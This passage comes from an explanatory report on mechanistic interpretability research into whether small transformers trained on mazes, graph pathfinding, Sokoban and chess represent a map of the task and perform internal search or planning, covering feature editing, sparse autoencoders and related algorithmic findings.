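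At a fork, the model has to find the open neighbours and then choose between them. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) found heads for both parts of this task in a single network. They trained small transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, also described as shuffled lists of connections. The transformers needed two layers to learn the task, which agrees with the maze team's estimate for its adjacency circuit. In the second layer, some heads attend to the connections of the current node, much as an adjacency head does, but give less weight to the one the path has just used. Other heads attend to the connections of the target. The first layer gives similar vectors to connections that are close together in the graph, and Cohen and colleagues proposed that the network chooses its next step by comparing the distances between these vectors. They wrote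 a program that follows this rule, and it found the shortest path in 99.3% of test cases, almost exactly as often as the transformer did.

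## Do the networks use their map of the maze, and does that show search?

Alex Spies and colleagues edited the maps inside two new models and checked whether the routes changed, a test that the 2023 paper lacked. They use "world model" only for a representation that both preserves the structure of the task and affects what the model does. They released their paper in December 2024, revised it in March 2025 and presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Spies is the first of its eight authors and Ivanitskiy is the third.

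### Stan and Terry

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers on loop-free mazes. Some mazes filled a 5×5 grid, and others covered a 6×6 grid more sparsely. They then picked the best model for each of two ways of encoding position. One model, nicknamed Stan, solves 96.6% of mazes, and the other, Terry, solves 94.3%. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, twice as many as jirpy.

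Attention compares the contents of vectors, so a transformer needs a way to mark each token's position. Stan has a learned encoding, which adds a separate vector for each position to the token's own vector. Training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the end of the longest training prompt. Terry has a rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on position. Position then affects how well two tokens match only through the distance between them. In the team's tests, only models with rotary encodings could solve any mazes with more connections than those in training.

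### How the models record a connection

Spies and colleagues found first-layer heads in both models that, at the semicolon after each connection, attend to the token one or three places back, where the connection's two cells are listed. These connectivity heads copy information about both cells into the semicolon's vector, so one vector can represent the whole connection. All four first-layer heads in Terry do this, as do three of the eight in Stan.

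Stan's heads divide the grid like a chessboard. One attends more to cells whose row and column numbers add up to an even number, and another to cells where the sum is odd. The third often splits its attention and sometimes takes over the odd-cell head's role. Any two neighbouring cells include one of each kind, so together the heads can pick up both ends of any connection. After about the hundredth token, the same heads shift to the cells five and seven places back, which belong to the previous connection. The list for a 5×5 maze ends at about that point, so Stan may have had less training on later positions. Terry's heads divide the grid less neatly.

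Spies and colleagues next studied how the semicolon's vector stores the connection. A network can fit more facts into a vector than the vector has numbers by letting the facts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate them. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Spies and colleagues trained an SAE on each model's vectors after the first layer. Each SAE had 2,048 features, of which about 21 were active at a time for Terry and 28 for Stan. When they put the rewritten vectors back into the model, its prediction error stayed the same. This check is stronger for Stan than for Terry, because replacing the vectors with zeros raises Stan's error from 6.35 to 8.61 but Terry's only from 8.18 to 8.52.

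To match features to connections, the team first compared mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for only some connections, partly because changing a connection can also change the route, which changes other features. They then trained decision trees, which classify inputs using a short series of yes-or-no tests, to detect from the features at a semicolon whether a particular connection had just appeared. For Terry, a single feature was almost always enough. Stan's trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and another, number 1422, that was the same for every connection. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same result.

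Two more checks linked these features to the connectivity heads. In Stan, the heads' output for each connection closely matched the SAE's feature, but only after the team subtracted the shared feature in whatever proportion gave the best match. The team also replaced each head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lacked the connection. This changed the connection's feature, and Stan's heads again divided the grid like a chessboard. Terry's features also changed, but with no clear division of labour among the heads.

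### Why earlier edits may have failed

The team uses Stan's pair of features to explain why earlier attempts to edit the map failed. A linear probe gives a single direction in which to move the vector, and in a model like Stan, moving along it also changes the shared feature, which the model uses at every connection. Spies and colleagues suspect that the shared feature exists because a model with a learned encoding doesn't fully separate position from the map.

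This is plausible, but the 2023 probes also read the map at a different token, the one that opens the path. If later layers get their information from the semicolons, editing a copy of the map at the path token could have little effect, even if the direction is good. Making probe edits at both places in Terry, which has no shared feature to disturb, would test this.

### Editing the map

To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and scored only those the model had solved before the edit. An edit counted as successful if the model then acted as though the maze had changed.

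In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). The text did not list this connection, but Terry's route changed as if the passage were open. Replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction alone had not changed the route, so the added feature caused the change.

Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. However, an addition also changes more than a removal does. It writes the connection at every semicolon (24 in a full 5×5 maze), while a removal changes little except at one, because the feature is already almost always zero at the others. A removal also leaves the two cells side by side in the text, where later layers might still detect them. The strength of the edit matters too, since additions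 with a fixed value of 10 were mostly less effective.

In Stan, additions worked in only 35% of cases. But Stan fails when given the same enlarged maze as text, because the extra connection makes the prompt longer than any in training. Its later layers can therefore sometimes handle more connections than the model can process from a prompt. All removals failed in Stan, but each removal test starts with the enlarged maze as text, which Stan can't solve even without the intervention, so these failures aren't evidence about how it uses its map.

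### What the edits show about search

The successful edits are good evidence that the models use these features to choose a route, but they don't show which algorithm the models use. A model could fill in dead ends, explore outward from the origin or work backward from the target. All of these methods depend on which cells are connected, so adding a connection could change the route under any of them.

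The semicolons also can't hold the route, because the list of connections comes before the origin and target in the prompt, and each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the semicolons, the model can store connections, and perhaps join them into longer stretches, but it has no information yet about where the route begins or ends. Any search for a particular route has to happen at later tokens. Spies and colleagues concentrate on how the first layer builds the map, and leave open what the other five layers do with it.

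The same kind of edit could reveal more if researchers sorted the results by the distance between the new passage and the point where the model must leave its old route to reach it. If the passage opens directly off the old route, a model that looks up only the neighbours of its current cell could detect the passage when it got there. But if the model must leave the route several steps earlier, and does, a distant change in the maze has affected its choice. The success rate at each distance would give some idea of how far ahead the model looks.

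Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 paper reports results from two more direct tests that tilmanr and colleagues had planned: probing for cells on the future path and changing the model's goal. Spies and colleagues mention features linked to the path only as a complication in isolating connections. In 2024, UnSearch still listed "goal representation and retargeting" as a possible project.

### Algorithms found in other transformers

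Other researchers have worked out the algorithm a transformer uses on related tasks. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a six-layer transformer about the size of hallway. It finds the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf, and solved 99.7% of new trees. Its first layer gathers the two ends of each connection at one token, much as Stan and Terry do. The model also copies the goal to the position where it will predict the next step. Each later layer then looks up the parent of the last node found, so the model starts at the goal and moves one level closer to the root with each layer.

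To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the head should find the same node if the account is right. The model's performance hardly changed on paths of up to five steps, the most that five layers can climb. On longer paths, the model runs several such chains at once from different nodes, stores them at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, and joins them. Its fallback heuristic is to prefer children of the current node that are not leaves.

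This is look-ahead, but it hardly fits the definition of search as comparing possible futures, because each node in these trees has only one parent, so there is only one path back from the goal. A maze model can't use the method unchanged. Maze connections have no direction, so a model working backward from the target would face a choice at every cell with three or four open neighbours.

A transformer can also get more steps by writing out its intermediate work instead of having more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyzes the same kind of task mathematically for a single-layer transformer that does this. Such a model can first trace the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

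*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that is closer to search. The researchers trained six-layer transformers to choose the next step towards a goal in graphs of up to 41 nodes, where connections run in one direction and never form a cycle. For each node, the model keeps a set of nodes reachable from it. If node 3 is in the set for node 1, and node 5 is in the set for node 3, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. The sets can double in size with each layer, so a few layers can cover a long route.

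Saparov and colleagues reconstructed this algorithm by changing attention weights and parts of the input to trace which operations affected the answer. It accounted for 92% to 99% of test cases in models trained on suitable data, depending on how far ahead the model had to look, and at most 5% in an untrained model. The trained models work out which next step leads to the goal without ever listing complete routes. NicholasKees and janus warned that a researcher could miss this kind of compressed search.

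How well a model learned this method depended on its training data. Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a choice by the length of the correct route or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In ordinary random graphs, the shorter of the two is usually one or two steps long. A model trained on such graphs was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five. A model trained on an even mix of difficulties was at least 96% accurate at every difficulty up to 20 steps.

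By Saparov and colleagues' measure, no choice along the route through the maze team's sample maze requires looking more than four steps ahead. If most training mazes are like this, a model could score well with a method that fails when the wrong branches are long.

Even with good data, fewer of the transformers' training runs succeeded as the maximum graph size grew towards 50 nodes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters did not make the task easier to learn. Models that could write out intermediate steps also had trouble as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not produce robust search, though they allowed that much larger models or other training methods might. The much larger language models that Davis and colleagues tested could solve far bigger problems, 30×30 mazes with 900 cells, at least some of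 the time, though it isn't clear from their scores how they did it.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a plan they could read and edit inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. For each square, the network stores numbers that indicate which way a box there will later move. Together these numbers form paths, which the network's weights extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. When two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network builds candidate plans, drops bad ones and selects among the rest before it moves.

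Taufeeque and colleagues backed up this account with interventions. The network holds the paths in 59 groups of numbers. When they erased what these groups had carried over from earlier moves, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other groups lowered it by 10.5%. By editing the box paths, they could make the network take a different move that they had chosen 86.3% of the time. After they strengthened the weights that extend paths, the network solved a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 levels.

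The edits to Terry changed a fact about the maze, from which Terry computed a new route, whereas the edits to the Sokoban network changed the plan itself. Getting a result like the Sokoban one in a maze transformer would require finding where it represents the cells it is going to visit. The team's planned probes might have found this.

Even if a network does search, the search may not determine its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the 15-layer transformer in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half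 of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Its vectors contained information about the future moves, and interfering with that information affected its chance of playing the right move. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the vectors to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A maze model could fail in the same way, by finding the correct route in its middle layers and then outputting a different one.
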